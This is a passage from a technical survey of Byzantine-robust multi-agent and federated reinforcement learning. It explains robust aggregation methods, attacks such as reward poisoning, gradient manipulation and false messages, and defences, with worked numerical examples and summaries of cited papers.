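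The simplest attack, sending everyone the same false value, passes the filter. If agent 4 is Byzantine and sends 100 to everyone in every round, all copies of its message agree, so the others accept it. With shrinking step sizes, they converge to 100, just as under plain averaging. A poisoned reward also passes. If agent 4 follows the algorithm but reads a reward of 0, its copies agree and the group settles on 15. Sending inconsistent values is a more sophisticated attack, but it fails in this group. If agent 4 sends −100, 0 and 100 to the other three, no two copies agree and everyone ignores it. Agents 1, 2 and 3 still accept one another's messages and reach 20, the exact value for their own average reward.

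## What changes when each agent has its own copy of the environment?

In the networks described so far, all agents act in one environment and earn different rewards. In distributed reinforcement learning, the agents usually have the same task, but each works in a separate copy of the environment. Several hospitals, for example, might want to learn one treatment policy, each from its own patients. The agents cooperate because one agent would take too long to collect enough data alone. They usually report to a server, which combines their results into a shared policy. In federated reinforcement learning, agents keep their raw records, which may be private or too large to send, and report only summaries such as policy gradients, which show how small changes to the policy's parameters would change the expected reward.

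When each agent has its own copy of the environment, its actions affect only that copy, so a Byzantine agent cannot alter what honest agents experience. All copies have the same transition probabilities and expected rewards, so honest agents estimate the same quantity and their reports differ only by sampling noise. If all agents report to a trusted server, a Byzantine agent also cannot send different values to different agents.

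### More data shrinks the error

Suppose each of the four agents in the running example has its own copy of the single-state environment, where rewards are random with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1. The correct value is 25 regardless of which agents are honest. Each honest agent averages n rewards and reports the average to a server. Agent 4 is Byzantine and reports a huge number instead. The server takes the trimmed mean of the four reports with f = 1 and divides it by 0.1.

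The server discards that number and the lowest honest average, then takes the mean of the other two. The middle honest average is correct in expectation, and the highest is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations if the averages are roughly normal. An average of n rewards has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the attack raises the estimated reward by about 0.42/√n and the value by about 4.2/√n. The table compares this with honest agents whose private rewards average 1, 2 and 3.

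| Rewards per agent | Error in the value, identical tasks | Error in the value, private rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0042 | 5 |

With 100 rewards per agent, noise alone would typically make even the average of the three honest reports wrong by about 0.58, which is more error than the attack adds. With private rewards, the honest agents' averages continue to differ however much data they collect.

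Small lasting differences between the honest agents' mean rewards are enough to restore the error floor. If those means are 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, the same attack causes an error of 0.5 even with unlimited data. Noise alone can cause an error that large at about 70 rewards per agent, so collecting far more would help little.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rate. Let m agents report n samples each, let a fraction α of the agents be Byzantine, and let σ measure the noise in one sample. Apart from constants and logarithms, the best achievable error in the mean is

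(σ/√n) (1/√m + α).

The first term is the ordinary noise in the pooled data, and the second is the effect of the attack. The second term dominates only when α exceeds 1/√m. With a hundred agents, that means more than ten are Byzantine.

This rate requires that the server can identify which agent sent each sample. Suppose a hundred agents supply 10,000 samples each and a tenth of all samples are false. If the false samples are scattered among all agents, the error stays at about 0.1σ however many samples there are. If they all come from ten agents, the error is about 0.001σ, because the server can compare whole batches, whose averages contain very little noise.

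### Combining batches of different sizes

Agents in practice rarely collect equal amounts of data. A server that weights reports by their size invites a Byzantine agent to claim a billion samples, and one that ignores size wastes information. Chen and colleagues propose an estimator called Weighted-Clique, which works as follows:

1. The server finds the (2αm + 1)-th largest batch size and treats every larger batch as if it had only that size.
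2. It draws a confidence interval around each batch's average. The interval's half-width is (σ/√n)·√(2 ln(2m/δ)), where n is now the reduced size and δ is a small allowed probability of failure.
3. It finds the largest set of batches whose intervals all share a common point.
4. It averages the means in this set, weighted by the reduced sizes.

With high probability, every honest interval contains the true mean, so the honest batches form a set of the required kind and the largest such set has at least (1 − α)m members. A Byzantine batch can join that set only if its interval overlaps the honest ones there. Its average is then within a few interval widths of the true mean, and the size limit caps its weight. For 100 agents with 10,000 samples each, α = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the proven bound on the error is about 0.038. Quadrupling each agent's data roughly halves this bound.

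The method needs α below ½ and at least 2αm + 1 agents with data. It also gains nothing from extra data held by a few agents, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can fully avoid this. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have 100 coin flips each, agent 3 has a million, and Byzantine agent 4 claims a million. Agents 3 and 4 report chances of heads that differ by 0.035. The 200 flips from agents 1 and 2 are too few to show reliably whether agent 3 or agent 4 is right, so agent 3's extra data doesn't help. This resembles the argument about private rewards, except that here more data from agents 1 and 2 would resolve the doubt.

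### Learning while the agents explore

Chen and colleagues use the estimator in an online algorithm called Byzan-UCBVI. It applies to environments with finitely many states (S) and actions (A), and episodes of H steps. The server computes a policy, all honest agents follow it in their own copies of the environment, and the server updates it from their reports.

The server updates the policy by working backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, it sends the agents its estimated values for the following step. For each state-action pair, every agent returns the number of times it has tried that pair and the average of the reward plus the next state's estimated value. The server combines these averages robustly and adds a bonus where the estimate is uncertain, to encourage exploration. Because all honest agents follow the same policy, they tend to collect batches of similar size,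 which suits the robust estimator.

An honest agent requests an update only when one of its counts has doubled. The server also limits how many requests it accepts from each agent, so a Byzantine agent cannot flood it. Over K episodes there are at most about mSAH log₂K updates.

The performance measure is regret, the total reward that the honest agents lose compared with following the best policy from the start. If α is at most about a third, regret grows no faster than

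(1 + α√m) H²S √(AmK),

up to logarithms. Dividing by the mK episodes shows that the average loss per episode falls in proportion to 1/√(mK) + α/√K. Both terms tend to zero, so the Byzantine agents slow learning but cannot keep the honest agents permanently away from the best policy. Chen and colleagues compare this with an algorithm by Jadbabaie and others (2022) for a related problem, whose regret can grow as K^(3/4). That algorithm allows different agents to be Byzantine in different episodes, however, while Byzan-UCBVI assumes that the same agents are Byzantine throughout.

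### When the message is the dataset

In the offline version, each of the m agents sends the server a dataset, and the server learns a policy from these datasets without further interaction with the environment. A Byzantine agent may invent its whole dataset, including the states, actions and rewards. Message corruption and data poisoning are then the same act, because the message is the dataset.

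The algorithm, Byzan-PEVI, again works backwards through the episode with the Weighted-Clique estimator, but it is pessimistic, so it subtracts the uncertainty instead of adding it. Chen and colleagues compare the result with any fixed policy that a user might have wanted, called the comparator, and require α to be below a third. If all honest agents have n episodes each, spread evenly over the relevant states, the learned policy falls short of the comparator by at most

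2Hp + C √κ H²√S (1/√(mn) + α/√n),

up to logarithms, where C is a constant. The other two symbols measure coverage:

- p is the expected number of steps per episode in which the comparator meets a state and action that too few honest agents have recorded. "Enough" means at least 2αm + 1 honest agents.
- κ compares how often the comparator visits a state with how often the honest data contain the comparator's action there. It is large when the comparator relies on rare records.

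Suppose twenty hospitals contribute data and up to two may be Byzantine. For the server to be sure of a reliable estimate, at least five honest hospitals must have used the treatment. If only four have, the condition fails even with a million records from each. Uneven data across hospitals enlarge the bound by a further factor. If one honest hospital has Lm records of a state and action and every other honest hospital has one, this factor is about L + 1.

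With full coverage, the gap disappears as the honest agents collect more data, but Nika and colleagues' bounds for corrupted records contain a term that remains however large the dataset is. The results differ because of where the false records are. If an outside attacker edits one record in a hundred at every hospital, no dataset is honest, so Chen and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies.

A variant of the estimator tolerates small changes to every agent's data. If no honest sample shifts by more than e, the proven error bound grows by at most 5e. Some added error of this kind is unavoidable, because comparing agents cannot reveal an equal shift in everyone's data.

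### Filtering gradients from a shared policy

Tables of values become impractical when there are many states, so federated systems often train a neural network with policy gradients. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents the first federated method with a convergence guarantee when some agents are Byzantine. The method tolerates faults in any fraction α of the agents below ½, and which agents are Byzantine may change from round to round.

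In each round, the server sends the current policy to K agents. Each honest agent records B trajectories (complete episodes) and returns its average gradient estimate. The server filters out suspect estimates, averages the rest and improves the policy in several small steps. These steps also use trajectories that the server samples from its own copy of the environment. The server could therefore learn without the agents, but they save it time.

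The filter assumes that the gradient estimate from any single trajectory is within a known distance σ of the true gradient, so two honest estimates are never more than 2σ apart. Averages over many trajectories are usually much closer. With ten agents and 1,000 trajectories each, the filter can use a radius of about 0.33σ:

1. The server finds the estimates that have more than half of all estimates within this radius.
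2. It picks the one closest to their mean and keeps every estimate within the radius of it.
3. If it has kept fewer than (1 − α)K estimates, it repeats both steps with a radius of 2σ, which is certain to keep every honest one.

Even after the third step, a Byzantine estimate that survives is at most 3σ from the true gradient. Fan and colleagues bound the expected squared length of the true gradient at the final policy. A length of zero means that no small change improves the policy to first order, though a very different policy may be better. The part of the bound due to Byzantine agents is

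96 α²σ²V / ((1 − α)²B),

where V grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. As in the estimate of a mean, this term shrinks when each honest agent collects more data.

Fan and colleagues tested the method with ten agents, three of them faulty, on the standard tasks CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah. The faulty agents sent random vectors, acted at random, or multiplied their correct gradients by −2.5. On HalfCheetah with three faulty agents, two unprotected federated methods did worse than a single agent learning alone, while the filtered method performed about as well as it did with ten honest agents. An attack designed to stay just inside the filter's limits reduced performance only slightly.

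### Doing without the server

A trusted server is a single point of failure. Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024) first improve the version with a server and then remove the server in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*.

In Jordan and colleagues' method, the server occasionally collects gradients computed on large batches from all agents and combines them robustly. In the other rounds it uses only a small batch of its own, so Byzantine agents have no influence on the new data. The analysis needs only a bound on the variance of the gradient estimates, not a limit on every trajectory. To bring the gradient's length down to ε, each agent needs a number of trajectories proportional to 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε^(10/3) in Fan and colleagues' bound. At ε = 0.01, the latter is nearly five times as large if the constants are equal. For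 a fixed fraction of Byzantine agents, Jordan and colleagues' bound also keeps falling as agents are added, while the attack term in Fan and colleagues' bound does not.

Without a server, each agent holds its own copy of the policy, and a Byzantine agent can again send different messages to different agents. This can undermine the redundancy between agents. Their environments are identical, but the correct gradient also depends on the current policy, so agents whose policies drift apart no longer estimate the same quantity. Jordan and colleagues therefore combine robust averaging of gradients with a protocol that keeps the honest agents' parameters close together. They prove a finite-sample guarantee when fewer than a quarter of the agents are Byzantine, so tolerating one Byzantine agent requires at least five agents in total. Every agent must be able to message every other in synchronised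 rounds.

### An attack on the direction of learning

Fang, Wang and Gong found a stronger attack on these filters in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier attacks tried to move the combined update as far as possible, which can leave its direction unchanged. Their "Normalized attack" instead maximises the angle between the combined updates with and without the attack. The attacker scales the honest combined update to length one and adds a vector whose sign is opposite to that of the average update in every parameter. It adjusts this vector's size by trial and error, and then the length of the whole false update.

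In the main tests, 9 of 30 agents were malicious, and the attacker knew every agent's update. On Cart Pole, the attack reduced the reward under Fan and colleagues' filter from 500 to 101.4. An attacker that knew only the malicious agents' updates still reduced it to 242.6. On Lunar Lander, the reward under a coordinate-wise median fell from 219.3 to −33.3.

These results do not contradict Fan and colleagues' theorem. With 30 agents, the theorem requires at least 25 trajectories per agent in each round, and the Cart Pole test used only 16. The Lunar Lander test met this requirement with 64, but at that batch size the attack term alone allows a squared gradient of about 7σ², which is large enough to permit serious damage. The guarantee becomes informative only with much larger batches.

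As a defence, Fang, Wang and Gong divide the agents into groups by a hash of their identity numbers, and each group trains its own policy with a robust rule. Each policy then proposes an action, and the system takes the majority choice. For continuous actions, it uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all proposals. With five groups, the reward on Cart Pole under the attack returned to 500. The reward stayed close to the fault-free level even when 40% of the agents were malicious. Plain averaging within the groups remained vulnerable.

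The proof for discrete actions assumes that one malicious agent can take over its whole group. If all five groups would have chosen the same action, two can change their votes without affecting the result, so the theorem covers at most two malicious agents. The tests used nine malicious agents. If nine are placed at random in five groups of six, they all fall within two groups in only about one in 6,500 cases. Otherwise they reach at least three groups, which is a majority. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the defence worked, and the defence must have relied on the robust rules inside the groups.

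The defence also reduces the benefit of cooperation, because each policy learns from six agents instead of thirty. Under Fan and colleagues' fault-free bound, each agent would need about 2.9 times as many trajectories.

### False rewards at a single agent

*Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024) studies an attacker who poisons one agent's rewards, for instance by feeding false signals to its sensors. The server takes a plain average of the agents' policies.

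The attacker may change a sequence of rewards by at most a Euclidean distance ε, its budget. It moves the sequence in the direction that lowers the agent's learning objective fastest. If the objective is the discounted reward with γ = 0.9 over a long episode, a budget of 1 lowers the first reward by about 0.44, the second by 0.39 and so on, which reduces the discounted total by 2.3. In actor-critic learning, the poisoned agent trains a private critic on the true rewards to guide the attack, and a public critic on the false rewards, which it sends to the server.

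Ma and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small change in one round can lower the shared objective if the changed update works against it. The experiments cover more rounds and several standard control tasks. With a budget of 1, one poisoned agent could damage groups of up to three or four agents, depending on the task. With a budget of 100, it could affect a group of 100. This is consistent with plain averaging, which dilutes one agent's error in proportion to the size of the group. A defence that gives less weight to unreliable agents reduced the damage on Cart Pole, Hopper and Walker2d but failed on HalfCheetah.

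The Byzantine fault model lets a faulty agent send any message, including exactly what an agent with poisoned rewards would send. Ma and colleagues describe Byzantine failures as relatively naive and weak compared with carefully designed attacks, which is true of some simulated failures, such as random noise, but not of the fault model itself. When each agent has its own copy of the environment, a poisoned agent can be treated as Byzantine even while the agents improve their policies, whereas in a shared environment this works only for a fixed policy. Fan and colleagues' guarantee for their filter therefore covers poisoned rewards at fewer than half of the agents if its other conditions hold, although Ma and colleagues did not test their attack against this filter.

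## What if the fault also reaches the agents' actions?

In a shared environment, a faulty agent's actions affect every agent's data, so Hairi and colleagues require Byzantine agents to act as prescribed. TD learning evaluates a joint policy from data that the agents collect by following it. If one agent acts differently, the data come from a different joint policy.

In a variant of the four-agent example, agent 4 is Byzantine and chooses between actions a and b. Each honest agent receives a reward of 1 when agent 4 plays a and 0 when it plays b. The prescribed policy plays each action half the time, so the honest agents should average 0.5 per step, for a value of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Even if every message is true, they learn a value of 0 if agent 4 always plays b and 10 if it always plays a.

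The defences against false messages do not help here, because the error comes from rewards that the honest agents really received. Those rewards are identical, so trimming would give their exact average whatever agent 4 sent. With a single state, false actions change only the vector b in the fixed point −A⁻¹b. With several states, they also change A, because they alter the transitions between states. If the process can reach some state only when agent 4 plays action a, and agent 4 never plays a, then no agent visits that state and its table entry keeps its starting value.

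In the networked setting, the honest agents see every action, which gives them one advantage over receivers of false parameters. If they know the prescribed policy, they can compare it with what agent 4 does. Under an even mix, the probability of twenty b's in a row is about one in a million. Smaller deviations take longer to notice. If agent 4 plays action a 45% of the time, the value falls to 4.5, and the honest agents need about 400 observations before the expected shortfall in a's reaches two standard deviations.

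### Reweighting the data

Agents that know both the prescribed policy and agent 4's actual behaviour can correct for the difference. They multiply each update by the prescribed probability of agent 4's action divided by its actual probability. If agent 4 plays action a 10% of the time, steps with action a get weight 0.5/0.1 = 5 and steps with action b get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted average reward is 0.1·5·1 + 0.9·0.56·0 = 0.5, which gives the correct value of 5.

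This correction has demanding requirements:

- The agents must observe the action that agent 4 really took.
- They must know or be able to estimate how often it takes each action in each state, which is difficult if its behaviour keeps changing.
- Agent 4 must sometimes take every action that the prescribed policy uses. If it always plays b, no weighting can reveal what a would have earned.

Figura and colleagues do not assume that agents know one another's policies, so the agents may lack the prescribed probabilities as well. Rare actions also require more data. If agent 4 plays action a only 1% of the time, each such step gets weight 50, and the agents need about a hundred times as many observations to reach the same accuracy as under the even mix.

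Linear features create another difficulty, because the weights correct the rewards and next states but not how often the process visits each state. Suppose the prescribed policy moves the process from state X to state Y and keeps it there, and a single feature equals 1 in X and 2 in Y. With γ = 0.9, an update in X contributes 1·(0.9·2 − 1) = 0.8 to A, and an update in Y contributes 2·(0.9·2 − 2) = −0.4. Under the prescribed policy the process stays in Y, so A is −0.4 and the estimate converges. Now suppose a Byzantine agent sends the process from Y back to X two times out of three. The process then spends 40% of its time in X, and even with correct weights A is 0.4·0.8 − 0.6·0.4 = 0.08. Because A is positive, the average update moves the estimate further from the fixed point. The usual proof that A is negative definite fails because the states and the reweighted next states no longer have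 the same distribution.

### Evaluating what the agents really do

Researchers can redefine what the critic should estimate instead of correcting the data. Figura and colleagues let Byzantine agents follow any policy, but their proof assumes that each of these policies changes more slowly than the critic learns and eventually stops changing. The critic then has a fixed target, which is the value of the honest agents' policies combined with the Byzantine agents' final policies. If agent 4 settles on playing action *a* 10% of the time, the correct estimate under this definition is 1, although the prescribed joint policy is worth 5.

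Figura and colleagues state that the honest agents should find the policy that works best with the Byzantine agents present, not the one that would be best without them. This is a reasonable target for policy improvement. Even when the honest agents have equal rewards, which removes the lasting error from false messages, the Byzantine agents' actions can still make the honest agents earn less.

Without the assumption, the estimate may never converge. Agent 4 can keep it oscillating by alternating ever longer runs of a and b. It can do much the same under trimming by alternating high and low messages, but here every message may be true.

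Honest agents still learned near-optimal behaviour in the grid-world experiments of Figura and colleagues, even though the adversaries kept changing their policies. This suggests that the assumption is sometimes stronger than necessary. But the agents in that task moved independently and affected one another's rewards only through collisions, so an adversary's actions had limited influence on the rewards the others could get.

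### From evaluation to decisions

Once partners may act arbitrarily, the value of a prescribed joint policy is often less useful than advice on what to do. In the example, give the honest agents a joint safe option that earns each of them 0.3 per step whatever agent 4 does, and call the prescribed behaviour "cooperating". There are now several questions with different answers:

| Question | Value in the example |
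|---|---|
| What is the prescribed joint policy worth? | 5 |
| What do the honest agents get from cooperating if agent 4 always plays b? | 0 |
| What is the most they can guarantee, whatever agent 4 does? | 3 |

An honest agent that always takes the safe option gives up 2 whenever agent 4 is reliable. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, try to avoid this loss by letting agents learn whom to trust. Every agent receives a hidden type, cooperative or adversarial, at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. An adversarial policy chooses the adversarial agent's actions. The analysis and experiments allow one adversary per episode. All cooperative agents share one reward, so there are no private rewards to average.

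Li and colleagues distinguish two goals. An "ex ante" policy maximises expected reward under the agents' initial beliefs about the types, assuming a worst-case adversary. They argue that earlier robust methods in effect aim at this. An "ex interim" policy instead uses beliefs that each agent updates from what it has seen. Suppose the honest agents initially think there is a 20% chance that agent 4 is an adversary that always plays b. Cooperating earns 0.8·5 = 4 on average, more than the safe 3, so an agent that never revises its beliefs always cooperates. But each b is twice as likely from the adversary as from a cooperative agent, so two b's in a row raise the 20% to 50%. Cooperating then earns only 0.5·5 = 2.5 per step on average, which is less than the safe option. Agents who knew the type from the start would average 0.8·5 + 0.2·3 = 4.6.

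Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists when the sets of states, observations and actions are finite, although the agents may have to randomise. They also prove that the ex interim policy eventually does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst adversary. The argument relies on beliefs converging to the true type, which requires the adversary's behaviour to reveal that type. An adversary that copies the prescribed mix of actions for a hundred steps leaves the honest agents' belief at 20%. It does no harm during that time but can still attack when the damage would be greatest.

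To update its beliefs exactly, an agent also needs to know the other agents' policies, and it doesn't know them once deployed. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the types, using episodes where the true types are available. Their learning algorithm updates the adversary faster than the cooperative agents, and it converges with probability one under standard but restrictive assumptions.

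In the experiments, a new adversary learned to do as much damage as possible through one agent while the cooperative agents' policies stayed fixed. On a matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft II battle, the method came close to the highest reward achievable under attack and matched a version that knew the true types. In the battle, agents trained without beliefs sometimes mistook an adversary's advance for help and retreated, leaving a weak ally exposed. All the tests used small teams and, as in training, only one adversary.

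### When nobody sees the executed action

Reweighting and belief updates use agents' observations of their partners' behaviour. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a setting where most of this information is unavailable. A central planner chooses a joint action, and an unknown, fixed group of compromised agents may replace their parts of it before execution. The planner observes its plan, the reward and the next state, but not the actions the agents carried out. Sun and Wang point out that filtering messages is not enough against this attack, because the harm comes from the executed actions.

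Sun and Wang look for policies with a high "security value", the reward a policy earns when the attacker replaces actions in the most harmful way. The best policy depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions, earning 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and the attacker controls agent 2. An attacker who sees agent 1's planned action can always choose the opposite, so the team earns 0 even if agent 1 randomises. If the attacker must choose before seeing that action, agent 1 can pick each action half the time and guarantee 0.5 on average. Sun and Wang prove in general that a policy without randomisation is enough against an attacker who sees the planned actions, but that randomisation may be necessary against one who does not.

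A planner cannot always learn a secure policy from experience, because a mild attacker hides what a worse one could do. For example, take two one-step tasks in which the attacker controls agent 2 and the team earns 1 whenever agent 2 plays 0. If agent 2 plays 1, only one of agent 1's two actions still earns 1, and this safe action differs between the tasks. If the attacker always plays 0, the team earns the full reward every time, but the planner never finds out which action is safe. In at least one of the tasks, it must therefore choose the unsafe action at least half the time on average, so its total shortfall in security over K episodes is at least K/2.

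Sun and Wang's learning algorithm keeps the expected shortfall below roughly

H²S√(AK) + D,

up to logarithms and constants, for episodes of H steps, S states and A joint actions. D is the expected total by which the team's returns exceeded what the worst attack on the same policies would have allowed. If the attacker always does its worst, D is zero and the average shortfall per episode falls in proportion to 1/√K. The planner never has to identify the compromised agents.

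The bound's constants are so large that it describes long-run growth rather than giving a practical guarantee. Even with one step, one state and two agents with two actions each, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about five million episodes. The algorithm must also solve an optimisation problem almost exactly in every episode, and Sun and Wang do not show that this can be done efficiently. They assume a central planner and public rewards, so the result does not transfer directly to agents who average private rewards.

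### Measuring how trained teams cope

Neither guarantee predicts how an ordinary trained team will behave when something goes wrong. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power-grid voltage. It defines robustness as the average discounted reward during a disturbance, and resilience as the reward after the disturbance ends, starting from the state it left behind. If agent 4 plays b for a while and then returns to the even mix, robustness suffers but resilience does not, because the example has only one state and so there is nothing to recover from. If an attack pushes a drone off course, however, the drone still has to recover after the attack stops.

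Their action faults are milder than Byzantine ones. At each step, a faulty policy replaces the trained one with probability 0.2 for a single agent, or 0.1 for every agent. The faulty policy acts at random, greedily chooses harmful actions, or learns to do as much harm as possible. If agent 4 were the single affected agent and its faulty policy always played action b, it would still play action a 40% of the time, and the value would fall only from 5 to 4.

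Better cooperation was associated with better robustness and resilience under mild disturbances, but the link weakened as disturbances became stronger. Robustness to one fault did not reliably carry over to another. Policies that withstood noise in all agents' actions could fail when a single agent received false observations. By contrast, in the 2023 paper's StarCraft and foraging tests, agents trained against false actions also coped with false observations. The later study covers more kinds of disturbance and more varied tasks, so the earlier success is weak evidence that training against one fault protects against others.

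Training settings often mattered as much as the choice of algorithm, and they mattered more in 9 of the 18 tasks. Sharing one set of network parameters among all agents, a common practice, could reduce robustness. A better combination of settings raised average robustness by about 35% and resilience by about 60%. These figures apply only to the tested disturbances and do not bound the damage a different attacker could do.

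### False messages that change honest actions

False messages can also change agents' actions when agents use messages to decide what to do. In the value-learning algorithms, agents exchange parameters, and their actions under a fixed policy depend only on the state. In many other systems, each agent sees only part of the environment and relies on its partners' messages for the rest. An honest agent that receives a false message may take a harmful action while following its policy exactly.

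*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) studies this attack. The malicious agent keeps its original policy for choosing actions, so its behaviour reveals little, but it adds a learned disturbance to the messages it sends. In a task where three predators must cooperate to catch prey, random disturbances did little damage, but learned ones reduced the team's return by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalised failed catches. In an easy traffic task, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2%.

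As a defence, Xue and colleagues trained a filter that estimates which messages are malicious and then reconstructs them. It raised the success rate in the traffic task to 96.4% and largely restored the predators' performance. But when they let the attacker adapt to the fixed filter, the predators' return fell again, by about 30% without the penalty and 20% with it. They then treated the problem as a game and repeatedly trained new attackers and filters against mixtures of the existing ones. The resulting mixture of filters did better than a single filter in every scenario they tested, with gains of about 2% and 11% in the two predator tasks. Using a mixture makes the defence less dependent on one attack, but the learned mixture only approximates an equilibrium and gives no worst-case guarantee.

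Sun and others (2023) proposed a defence called Ablated Message Ensemble. As Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, an agent considers several random subsets of its messages and acts on their consensus, assuming that fewer than half of the messages are harmful. Small subsets make it easier for true messages to form a majority, but each subset gives the agent less information to act on. For example, if two of five messages are false, three of the five single messages are true, but only three of the ten possible pairs contain no false message.

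Yu and colleagues use the agent's own observations instead. If a message places a target where the agent has already searched, the agent has reason to doubt it. In their method, each message adds to the agent's preferences for the available actions, and a trained estimator multiplies this contribution by a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent's own observations favour left by 1 point, and a false message favours right by 4. The method turns point differences into probabilities with a logistic function, so the agent goes right 95% of the time at full weight, but only 35% of the time at a weight of 0.1.

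Yu and colleagues report that this method outperformed the message ensemble and two other methods in three tasks under four kinds of attack. Its protection depends on how well the estimator recognises harmful messages, and they trained the estimator on only two kinds of attack. They count a message as reliable if it recommends the action the agent would most likely choose without interference, so the estimator judges a message's usefulness rather than its truth.
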